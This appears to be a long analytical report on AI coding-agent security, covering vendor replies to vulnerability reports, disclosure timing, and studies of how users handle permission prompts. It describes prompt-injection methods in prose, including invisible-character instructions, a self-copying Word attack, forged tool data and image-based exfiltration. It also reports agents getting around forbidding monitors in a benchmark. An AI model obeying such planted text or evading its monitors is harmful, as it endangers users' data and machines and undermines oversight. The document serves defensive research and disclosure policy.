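In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a design flaw in MCP, which Anthropic created. MCP's local connection method starts a tool as a program on the same machine as the agent, using a command stored in the settings. OX Security argued that anyone who could influence that command could run their own code, and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were exposed. Anthropic declined to change the protocol. It considered the behaviour expected and held developers who build on MCP responsible for checking what goes into those settings.

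The estimate covers systems that might be vulnerable. A given system's vulnerability depends on whether its developer lets outsiders access the setting, so a tool that only its owner can configure is at much lower risk.

Anthropic's reply is a strong defence of the mechanism itself. A method for starting local programs has to start the program it is given, and any restriction would break some legitimate tools. Someone who can already change the settings on a machine can often do worse things to it. If a product accepts such a setting from a stranger through a web page, the mistake is most naturally attributed to the product.

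But many developers made that mistake, and each has to find and correct it separately. A safer default in the software kits that Anthropic supplies could protect many of them at once, much as parameterised queries spared programmers from checking every database entry by hand. The reply that nothing can be fixed in the model doesn't rule out such a default, because the command is a setting that ordinary code can inspect. The remaining disagreement is over how many tools a restriction would break, and whether developers could get around it too easily for it to be worthwhile.

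Anthropic also encourages users to write their own MCP servers (the connected tools) or use ones from trusted providers, and says that it does not audit any of them for security. This advice helps someone choosing a tool, but it does little for the customers of a company whose product passes a stranger's input into the settings, since they may not know that the product uses MCP.

### The case for leaving the behaviour alone

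Email providers don't issue a CVE each time a spam message gets past their filters. People understand that a filter's judgments are guesses and that spammers will keep testing it. The same is true of a classifier that judges an agent's actions. If each miss counted as a vulnerability, the vendor would have to fix every new wording or arrangement that an attacker could think of. Crosley argues that promising to catch determined attacks would be worse than the reply Rehberger got, because no classifier can do that and developers would rely on the promise.

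He cites a benchmark called EvasionBench, in which each of 50 tasks required an operation that a monitor forbade. Given three tries, agents got around the monitor in up to 88 per cent of cases, with no attacker involved. If agents can get around a monitor that often when they are only trying to finish a task, attackers who can practise in private have a good chance of doing so too.

Stricter classifiers also block more harmless actions. Anthropic measured this with its own classifier, which runs a quick filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding the slower check raised the misses to 17 per cent and cut the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4 per cent. Anthropic accepted more risk so that people would keep using the agent in this mode. Users who find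 the checks too irritating can turn them all off, which would leave them less protected than an imperfect classifier does.

Both sides largely agree that isolation is the real protection. Anthropic claims that its sandbox ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", so that a hijacked agent cannot steal the user's keys or contact an attacker's server. Rehberger recommends a container or virtual machine with limited network access, and Willison agrees. When Aonan Guan found a way out of the network limits of Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic quietly fixed it, and in September it fixed another fault in the sandbox's list of forbidden addresses. Anthropic repairs holes in the sandbox but treats misses by the classifier as expected, which is how a vendor would behave if it really regarded only the sandbox as a boundary.

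Still, those two faults show that "fully isolated" is too strong. Crosley also reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's objection that sandboxes are only a small part of the solution when agents need outside information to be useful. Something has to judge the traffic that the sandbox lets through, and that is often another model. The vendor's argument is therefore strongest for work that needs little or no outside access, such as testing code on a copy of a project, and weaker for an agent that has to read and reply to email.

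### What defaults and marketing tell users

Critics of the reply mostly accept its engineering but complain that Anthropic gave users a different impression. In July 2026, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the August announcement, her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked on Twitter that Anthropic should have called it "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Eighteen days before Rehberger's report, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for independent confirmation and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

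Remarks on a stage or on Twitter carry less weight than documentation, and the announcement included the limits. But its main message was about safety. Anthropic wrote that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested", and reported that it blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, against 13.6 per cent for paid testers. Those results may well justify preferring auto mode to manual approval, but they are hard to reconcile with a reply that calls it a convenience feature. Rehberger thought Anthropic sent mixed messages by reporting zero successful attacks and dismissing his report. Crosley thinks the dismissal was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Crosley's reading fits the evidence better, because the zero is accurate for the 72 scenarios and misleads only when used as a general description.

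The default matters more than the publicity, since many users never choose a setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an opt-in research preview for Team customers. Anthropic wrote then that it was meant for people who were skipping permission prompts altogether, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. For someone who checked every action carefully, it was "arguably a regression". Claude Code's documentation now describes it as the starting mode on every plan, so it also reaches careful users who never chose it. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow for Pro, Max and Team customers. Users still have to turn on the sandbox on their own machine.

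### Three questions for the judge

A reply of "intended behaviour" deserves more trust when the vendor can answer three questions well. The researcher, a coordinator such as CERT/CC or a company deciding whether to allow the product can use these questions to judge the reply. The questions cover good security practice, not legal responsibility.

**Did the vendor state the limit where the user would see it?** A warning in the notice that appears when a risky mode starts is far better than one on a page that users have to look for. Claude Code partly does this for auto mode. When the default first puts someone into auto mode, it displays a notice that links to the page with the warning. In a terminal, the notice appears only once, and the user has to follow the link to see the warning. The warning is also general, and a user would learn more from being told that ordinary web pages can lead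 the agent to run hostile code. With MCP, the people at risk may be customers of a product that uses it, and advice to developers won't reach them.

**Is the safe setting the default?** If a user had to turn off a protection for the exploit to work, the vendor has a good case. Rehberger's attack worked in the default mode. If Anthropic's own comparison is right, switching the default back to manual approval might not help, so the relevant safe setting is isolation. Anthropic already runs Claude Code sessions on its own servers in separate virtual machines with limited network access by default. On a user's own computer, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine for work involving outside web services, but leaves the user to set one up.

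**Could the vendor easily remove the risk?** Removing it altogether would be difficult for a coding assistant. Anthropic notes that its sandbox needs configuring for each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation. Reducing the risk is easier. Anthropic could add the specific warning to the notice with little effort, and could offer to start the sandbox whenever a session begins to read pages from the open web. For MCP, a check in the official software kits looks practical, though only a trial with existing tools would show how many it broke.

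On these answers, Anthropic was entitled not to treat Rehberger's finding as a broken guarantee, but the case for a clearer notice and a safer default is strong. The MCP reply is weaker, because a vendor that can reduce a risk for thousands of products with one change needs a better reason for leaving the work to each product's developers. If a vendor does poorly on all three questions, the researcher should treat the exploit as an unrepaired vulnerability when planning publication, however the vendor has labelled the report.

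## Deciding when to publish and how much of the exploit to show

Whether a vendor fixes a flaw, disputes it or stops answering, the researcher still has to decide separately when to tell the public and how much to reveal. A researcher can announce an unfixed flaw without showing how to exploit it, or release a working exploit months after users have the fix.

### Who gains and who is exposed

| Choice | Who gains | Who is exposed |
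|---|---|---|
| Publish after a fix | Users who update, and the vendor, which can work without a rush | Anyone an attacker reaches before the fix, since they had no warning |
| Publish at an announced deadline | Users who can protect themselves without a fix | Users who cannot, if the vendor has missed the deadline |
| Publish at once | Users who hear quickly and can act | Everyone else, since the vendor has had no time to work |
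| Show only the effect | Users deciding whether to keep the product | Few people, though outsiders cannot check the claim |
| Explain the mechanism | Security teams and makers of similar products | Users of unrepaired products, if a skilled attacker rebuilds the exploit |
| Release a working proof of concept | Researchers and customers who want to test a fix | Unprotected users, now from unskilled attackers too |

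Explaining how an exploit works helps attackers more when the target is an agent than with most software. An expert can need weeks to turn a description of an ordinary memory fault into a working exploit, but someone who learns that hidden text in a document can steer an office assistant may start writing such text the same afternoon. Withholding the exact wording therefore protects users for less time than withholding ordinary exploit code.

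### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who later reported the attack on Claude Code's auto mode, faced these decisions repeatedly in August 2025. That month he published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Most were about coding agents, and he had first reported the flaws to the vendors privately. In the post introducing the series, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that many vendors had fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, while others had ignored his reports for months and a few had stopped replying.

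The table shows the state of repairs at eight vendors when Rehberger published. It covers 20 of the 29 posts listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. It leaves out two other posts about these vendors, one on OpenAI's Codex and one on Windsurf's connections to MCP tools.

| Vendor and product | Posts counted | State at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer, Kiro) | 4 | Fixed. One flaw that let an attacker run commands took 13 days |
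| Amp | 3 | Fixed |
| Microsoft (GitHub Copilot) | 1 | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Google (Jules) | 3 | Not fully fixed after about 12 weeks, as far as Rehberger could tell |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 1 | No answer about a fix at least nine months after the report |
| Windsurf | 3 | No answer about a fix after about three months |
| Cognition (Devin) | 3 | No answer about a fix after more than 120 days |
| All-Hands AI (OpenHands) | 2 | No fix after 148 days |

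Three of the eight vendors had fixed the flaws. The other five had not, or did not tell Rehberger. He chose which products to test, so this is a poor guide to the industry. Google and Windsurf also had slightly less than the 90 days that Project Zero allows. But Google had known about one underlying weakness for much longer. In February 2024 it accepted a report that its models obey instructions written in invisible characters, as Rehberger recounts in *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*.

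Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, suggested that vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed when a fix would have made the tool much less useful. That fits agents that need to run commands and reach the internet, but not a leak that Rehberger found in OpenHands, Jules and Windsurf, in which the agent sent out data by displaying an image from an attacker's site. An agent loses little if it can show images only from trusted sites, and Microsoft had already fixed a similar leak in GitHub Copilot. For OpenHands at least, poor handling of reports is a better explanation. In *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, Rehberger describes getting no reply for 17 days, until he complained publicly that nobody was sorting the project's security reports.

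Publishing can be useful even after a fix, as Amazon's case shows. Rehberger told Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on 4 July that hostile text could make Amazon Q run commands without the developer's consent. AWS fixed the flaw on 17 July without announcing it. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, AWS then asked him to delay publishing for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE, but eventually decided against one because the attack "first requires system compromise". He published the complete exploit. On 7 October AWS issued a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), in which it named his posts, listed the affected versions and told customers to upgrade. Since AWS presented the bulletin as a response to the posts, customers might never have received it without them.

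Rehberger mostly decided how much of an exploit to show based on whether the flaw had been fixed. ChatGPT and Windsurf had no confirmed fixes, so he explained how the attacks worked but withheld the exact hostile text. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he promised to release the ChatGPT text once OpenAI had fixed the flaw. He was less cautious with OpenHands, where he showed the text although no fix existed.

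Publishing exploits got vendors' attention more reliably than it got the flaws fixed. All-Hands AI replied on the day Rehberger published, though he had also emailed the company the day before. Windsurf was slower. In August, Rehberger's *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025) described how the agent could leak data through its tool for reading web pages. In October, the security company Tenable (2025) was still asking Windsurf for an update on a fix involving the same tool, and reminding it that publication was set for 13 October.

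### An attack that copied itself

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported an attack he had found in Copilot for Word on 6 March 2026. Microsoft kept working on the attack, which made it harder for him to decide when to publish. Copilot copied the attack's hidden text from one document to the next, and the text could also make it halve the figures in a user's financial report. Willison (2026) explained in *AI Worming through Word* that the text could keep spreading without the attacker's original document.

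According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first mitigation, in early April, blocked Måløy's original wording, but he got the attack working again the same week by rewording it. On 14 July Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and Måløy got past that too the next day. He offered Microsoft two more weeks, then published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, while the attack still worked. He described the mechanism in detail but withheld the exact text, as The Next Web reported in *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

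A 90-day deadline would have expired on 4 June. Waiting longer was reasonable while Microsoft was still trying fixes, especially because the attack could spread by itself. But for nearly five months, users did not know that an outside document could alter their figures. By withholding the text, Måløy denied attackers a finished exploit, and companies could still learn from the description which documents to keep away from Copilot.

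Both of Microsoft's fixes failed when the wording changed. If the harness had removed hidden text from source documents before the model read them, that might have blocked this route. Rehberger notes in *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* (2025) that Amp and Amazon Q already handle invisible characters in the application. Attackers could still write their instructions in visible text, but users would then have some chance of noticing them.

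### Whether private reports mislead users

In his April 2025 essay on mbgsec, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that private reports of successful prompt injections can do harm. He starts from the claim that nobody can fix prompt injection. When a vendor blocks one hostile prompt, another turns up, often the same day. Calling the flaw fixed "numbs defenders", because customers believe the danger has gone. Bargury sees each successful injection as a demonstration of the risk the vendor chose to accept in exchange for power, and he thinks customers need to see such demonstrations to decide whether they accept the trade.

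He compares prompt injections with malware. Security companies share the hash of a new virus as soon as possible, rather than reporting every virus privately to Microsoft or Apple. The hash is a fingerprint that lets defenders recognise the file.

A malware hash helps defenders without giving attackers anything to use. A hostile prompt has no equivalent, because a fingerprint of its text stops matching as soon as someone changes a word, and sharing the text itself gives it to attackers. Criminals also already have most of the malware that companies share, but they may not have a researcher's new injection.

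Bargury's claim that nothing can be fixed holds for the model's tendency to follow hostile text. An injection also needs some way to do damage, and vendors have closed several of these:

- AWS released three updates in July and August 2025 that made Amazon Q and Kiro ask the developer before taking actions that their harnesses had let through. In Kiro this applied only in its supervised mode.
- Google repaired Gemini CLI in 28 days. SC Media (2025) describes how the security company Tracebit had found that the agent could run an attacker's commands and send out data without displaying them.
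- Anthropic blocked a route by which its coding agent's file-reading tool could reach a GitHub job's access keys, after a report from Microsoft (2026).

In each case hostile text could still fool the model, but the vendor had removed one route to serious harm, so advice to update was accurate. Private reporting gave the vendor time to remove that route before attackers learned of it.

Bargury supports private disclosure of mistakes in an agent's architecture but objects to using it for each new prompt. Google instead applies the same disclosure policy to generative AI as to any other bug. Bargury's distinction is useful, but a researcher seldom knows at the start which kind of exploit they have. A short private period gives the vendor time to look for a change to the harness. If the vendor only blocks the reported wording and a new wording works, more secrecy will probably achieve little.

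By that standard Måløy could have published in April. The attack's ability to spread was a good reason to be more patient.

### When other people can find the same flaw

Another reason to publish early, raised by open-source maintainers, is that attackers may find the flaw anyway. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote on the oss-security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported after research with a language model, in which case he would stop trying to keep such reports secret. Alan Coopersmith replied in May that other maintainers seemed to agree, including those of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses.

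An account called ROI AI, which Bachmeyer suspected was a bot set up to promote a product, objected that private reports let maintainers work to their own timetable, while publication puts them under pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer (2026) answered in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that secrecy can delay the patch and may bring no benefit if somebody else runs the same tool. That person might send the project a duplicate report, or might start attacking while the maintainers are still keeping the vulnerability secret. He would treat duplicate reports as a signal to end the embargo and work faster.

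There is evidence that different people find the same flaws in agents. One Month of AI Bugs post covered a flaw in Anthropic's tool for giving agents access to files, and Willison notes that Elad Beber had independently reported the same flaw. Three people share credit for the later Gemini CLI flaws, and Anthropic expects many duplicate reports about its permission prompt.

Still, the maintainers' argument depends on a patch being possible. Bachmeyer wants to end secrecy partly to speed up repairs, which might work for a harness flaw. If the weakness is in the model, ending secrecy informs users and attackers at the same time and may not lead to a repair any sooner. A finder's use of a language model also shows only that others could find the flaw the same way. Secrecy is probably worth little if a publicly available model found the flaw in ten minutes, but it may be worth a good deal if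 the researcher needed weeks of specialist work.

### When the vendor stops answering

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published full details of a flaw in the coding tool Cursor on 14 July 2026. On Windows, Cursor would run a program that an attacker had placed in a project as soon as the developer opened the project, without involving the model. According to the timeline in its *Cursor 0day* (2026), Mindgard first reported the flaw privately on 15 December 2025. HackerOne, which handled vulnerability reports for Cursor, closed the report as out of scope on 16 January and reopened it the same day after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard later asked for updates but got none from Cursor, and on 1 June it told HackerOne that it intended to publish.

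Mindgard called this full disclosure because it withheld no details, though it had waited seven months to publish. It also told users they could protect themselves by opening unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment or by having administrators block the program.

Cursor replied in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that the flaw was outside the scope of its bug bounty, and admitted that it had not updated Mindgard in good time. A user on Cursor's forum then asked for an official notice in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), because the only source for the fix was a press report. The report said Cursor had fixed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Cursor confirmed on the forum that it had changed how the product looks for programs and that the planted file no longer runs.

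If the press date is right, Mindgard published a working attack without knowing that a fix existed. An email from Cursor could have prevented this and let both companies tell users to update. The timing suggests that the announced publication, or press enquiries about it, finally prompted the fix, though Cursor may already have been working on it.

### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, published an exploit called Friendly Fire. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that an attacker who can alter an open-source library can plant text and a program in it so that a coding agent asked to check the library for security flaws may run the program on the user's machine. The attack worked against Claude Code in auto mode and OpenAI's Codex in the equivalent setting. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6,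 and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The researchers released the hostile text, the supporting files and instructions for reproducing the attack, but replaced the harmful program with a harmless one. They offered the original only to AI companies and other researchers who asked for it. This stopped people from causing damage with an unmodified copy, but would not do much to stop a competent attacker, who could supply their own harmful program. The difficult part was getting the agent to trust the program, and the researchers had explained how to do that.

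Milanov and Khlaaf wrote that the exploit fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but that they had told both companies and offered to help them check it. They did not say when they had told them. They said they were putting publication ahead of further research so that users could protect themselves quickly. The Hacker News quoted no reply from either company. The exploit might have qualified under the 50 per cent rule in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty if the researchers had measured its success rate, but they said only that they had repeated it "numerous times, with success".

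There was a reasonable case for publishing early here, because users could stop giving untrusted libraries to an agent that can run commands, without waiting for a vendor to act. The Hacker News pointed out that the exposure was limited to people who had chosen one of these modes, and that nobody had reported real attacks. Five weeks later Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans, so the first limit now protects far fewer people.

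The institute drew a much broader conclusion. In its summary of the research, it advised organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, because models cannot reliably tell untrusted data from instructions. The exploit strongly supports part of this advice, since an agent that reads strangers' code, can run commands and has access to the machine is dangerous. The researchers' narrower recommendation covers that combination.

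The exploit does not show that every defensive use is equally dangerous. An agent that can only read code cannot run the planted program, though the text might still persuade it to call the library safe. The researchers answer that sandboxes have flaws too, and cite two in Claude Code's sandbox, but they did not try to escape from a sandbox themselves. The case for their advice also depends on how many flaws an organisation would miss if it stopped using agents and reviewed the code some other way, which the exploit does not measure.

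### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows why researchers can reasonably disagree about timing. Suppose that everyone who uses a product would suffer the same harm from an attack. Let q be the chance that an attacker hits a given user on a given day if the flaw stays private, and p the chance after publication for a user who takes no precautions. Let a be the share of users who protect themselves once they hear about it, and suppose that their protection works completely. Publishing then lowers the expected harm when

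q > (1 − a) × p

The left side is each user's daily risk while the flaw stays private, and the right side is the average daily risk after publication, when only the unprotected share, 1 − a, remains exposed. The numbers below are invented, with q at 0.01 per cent, p at 0.1 per cent and a million users.

| Decision | Users who act | Expected victims per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw private | None | 100 |
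| Publish | 50% | 500 |
| Publish | 90% | 100 |
| Publish | 95% | 50 |

Publishing is better than waiting if the share of users who act is above 1 − q/p, which is 90 per cent here. This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If other people are already finding the flaw and q is really 0.06 per cent, publishing is better even when only half the users act. If the researcher describes only the effect, and p therefore rises to just 0.02 per cent, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

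The inequality covers one day and ignores how long the danger lasts. Let T be the number of days until a repair if the flaw stays private, and S the number if the researcher publishes. As long as the chances are small, publishing is better when q × T > (1 − a) × p × S. Suppose a vendor would take 144 days to repair the flaw in private and 14 days under public pressure. Even if only half the users act, the risk per user over the whole period is about 1.4 per cent in private and 0.7 per cent in public. If publication does not speed up the repair, T and S are equal and the original inequality applies.

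The model leaves out several factors. Attackers will probably be most active just after publication, while users take time to react. Large companies with security teams are more likely to act than individuals, so the users who remain exposed may be the least able to cope with an attack. Some users would have to give up a tool they rely on to protect themselves. A self-copying attack such as the one in Word can spread from a careless user to a careful one, so users' risks are not always separate, as the model assumes. The model also covers only one flaw, so it doesn't account for how a researcher who always waits gives vendors less reason to hurry next time.

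### Evidence on disclosure and real attacks

No researcher knows q, p or a for a particular flaw, but there is some evidence about each. The share of users who end up protected, a, depends mainly on whether a fix exists and how it reaches them. When the security company Wiz published a proof of concept for another Amazon Q flaw in June 2026, AWS said that the affected component updates itself unless a customer's network prevents it, SecurityWeek reported. With such updates, a may be close to 100 per cent within days, after which publishing the details adds little risk. Friendly Fire had no patch, so users had to hear about it and change how they worked, which far fewer of them probably did.

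Evidence from ordinary software gives cautious support for deadlines. Vendors fix nearly all of Project Zero's reports in time, but the team does not compare this with similar reports that had no deadline. A case involving PHP, the programming language behind many websites, shows how a small leak can raise p. According to a timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), Wiz reported serious flaws to PHP's security team on 24 August 2026. PHP planned to release the patches on 22 October, but moved the release a day earlier after news of the flaws leaked without technical details.

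A security firm that had also reported the flaws then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread, and according to the account that Willison (2026) quoted, they helped other people build exploits faster. The video revealed only a few additional details. Even showing an exploit's effect may therefore help attackers, because it confirms that the exploit is possible and suggests where to look. This was a single case, and the patch would also have given attackers clues.

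Evidence about q for prompt injection is much weaker. Microsoft began the research behind its Claude Code report after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, but these sightings do not show how often attempts succeed. Milanov and Khlaaf mention that the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, planted text telling coding agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code caught it, though other agents did not. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that an intruder got a data-wiping prompt into a public release of Amazon Q in July 2025, but the prompt apparently could not run.

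Reports that nobody has exploited a flaw are also hard to interpret. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch, a set of flaws in its consumer Copilot, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the researchers who found them had seen no sign of real attacks. That is mildly reassuring about keeping flaws private for that long, but outsiders cannot inspect Microsoft's logs, and a successful injection can look like normal agent activity.

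A researcher who cannot estimate q can still influence the other two numbers. If a deadline passes without a fix, they can describe the effect and explain which settings or habits prevent it, while sharing the exact text only with the vendor, a coordinator and testers who ask for it, as Måløy did in part. Once most users have a fix, releasing the proof of concept lets customers check that the fix works and lets other vendors test their own products.

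## What users can catch, and what protects them when they cannot

Until a vendor's fix for an exploit has reached every user, the remaining safeguard is often a warning or a permission prompt, and both rely on the user's caution. The user has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent is about to do, be able to refuse without giving up the task, and keep this up for hours. Several research groups tested these abilities in 2026, and many people did badly on each.

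### Noticing that something is wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people agents they had compromised in advance. Each participant did three realistic tasks, such as choosing the best applicant from a set of CVs, while hidden text, a poisoned memory or an altered tool steered the agent. The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. When participants had seen only a disclaimer at the start, they noticed 8.6 per cent of the attacks. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 per cent.

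The alert nearly tripled detection, but participants still missed three quarters of the attacks. It appeared only when the agent's output looked suspicious, so an attack that the vendor's software did not recognise would not trigger it. The researchers had picked attacks that worked in more than 93 per cent of trial runs, so their figures show how often people notice that an agent has been hijacked but do not measure how often hijacking happens.

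Technical knowledge did not help participants notice attacks. Under the disclaimer, professionals with advanced computing experience noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Three quarters of all participants had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

Users also have to notice errors that no attacker planted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers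 fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Knowing that agents can be dangerous does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents. Of those who had heard of one, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the survey does not show that knowledge makes people careless. But it gives vendors little reason to expect that publicising an incident will change what users approve.

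### Understanding the request

A user who reads every prompt can still be deceived if the prompt omits the fact that matters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of attacks that exploit this. An agent relies on facts supplied by its tools, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which, and the model receives these facts in the same stream of text as the comment. An attacker can therefore write a comment that the model mistakes for a record from the tool. The agent then continues the user's task using the forged fact. The attacker only needs a way to post something the agent will read and a rough knowledge of how the agent formats its data.

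| What the user asked for | What the attacker forged | Effect once the user approves | What the approval prompt left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a shop's product reviews | Which button is which | The agent buys something | Which element the agent would click, and why |
| The maintainer's fix from a discussion on GitHub | Who wrote a comment | The attacker's command runs on the developer's machine | That a stranger had written the comment |
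| A review of a proposed change, and a merge if it is safe | The result of a check that never ran | Malicious code enters the project | That the agent had not read the code |

The first attack worked against Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, and the other two worked against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The coding agents displayed their reasoning with the request, but that reasoning was based on the forged fact, so it read like a sensible account of a routine step. A developer could have caught the last attack by reading the change on GitHub, but Choi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of having an agent review it.

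Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the forgery succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of tests on structured data and in 33 to 100 per cent of tests on web pages. Vendors have since released stronger models, which may do better. Defences against ordinary prompt injection held the success rate of injected instructions below 1 per cent, but forged data still succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack and that the researchers had heard of no fix, released or planned.

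Many prompts are uninformative even without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31 the prompt was too opaque to judge. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

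Users tend to overrate their understanding of what agents do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63 per cent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, slightly under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default.

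Showing people something concrete to check may help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their files were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without a close look. Carefully reading the agent's code in general made no such difference. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of it, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without a close look.

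### Refusing without giving up the task

Refusal is a realistic option only if the user can still get the work done. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents with the research on permission systems and finds that users often have to choose between answering constant prompts and leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer they have little control over. One of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that prompts every ten seconds defeat the purpose of working faster. Some developers do the risky step themselves, such as deleting files by hand, but many users turn to an agent because they don't know how to do such steps.

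Letting people set rules in advance might protect them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip. One group was asked about every action. A second was asked only about the actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

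| How the group controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 40% |
| Approved what a model passed on | 54% | 46% |
| Set standing rules | 40% | 67% |

The group with standing rules did worst, mainly because its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then usually said yes when asked. Yan cannot tell why they agreed more readily. Having written the rules may have made them feel protected.

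The study has several weaknesses. It had one author and no real money or messages at stake, and the last participants all went into the group with rules instead of being assigned at random. Some unrequested actions were also welcome. Even in the group asked to approve each action, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, people who rejected 60 per cent of unrequested actions did far better than the professional testers in Anthropic's study. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the consequence in plain language.

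### Keeping it up for hours

Browser and phone makers faced the problem of repeated warnings long before agents existed. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that 17 per cent of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to an Android app's permissions while installing it. A year later, in *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of warnings about a website's security certificate, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so people had learned that ignoring them had little consequence. An agent's permission prompts are more like the certificate warnings, since nearly all of them concern safe actions.

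Anthropic published the largest test of such prompts in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89 per cent).

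Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a human had approved, while humans refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human check added almost nothing to the classifier here. People refused only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, and 110, about one in ten, would still have got through.

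Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. If the timing was not random, testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, for example by clicking faster throughout.

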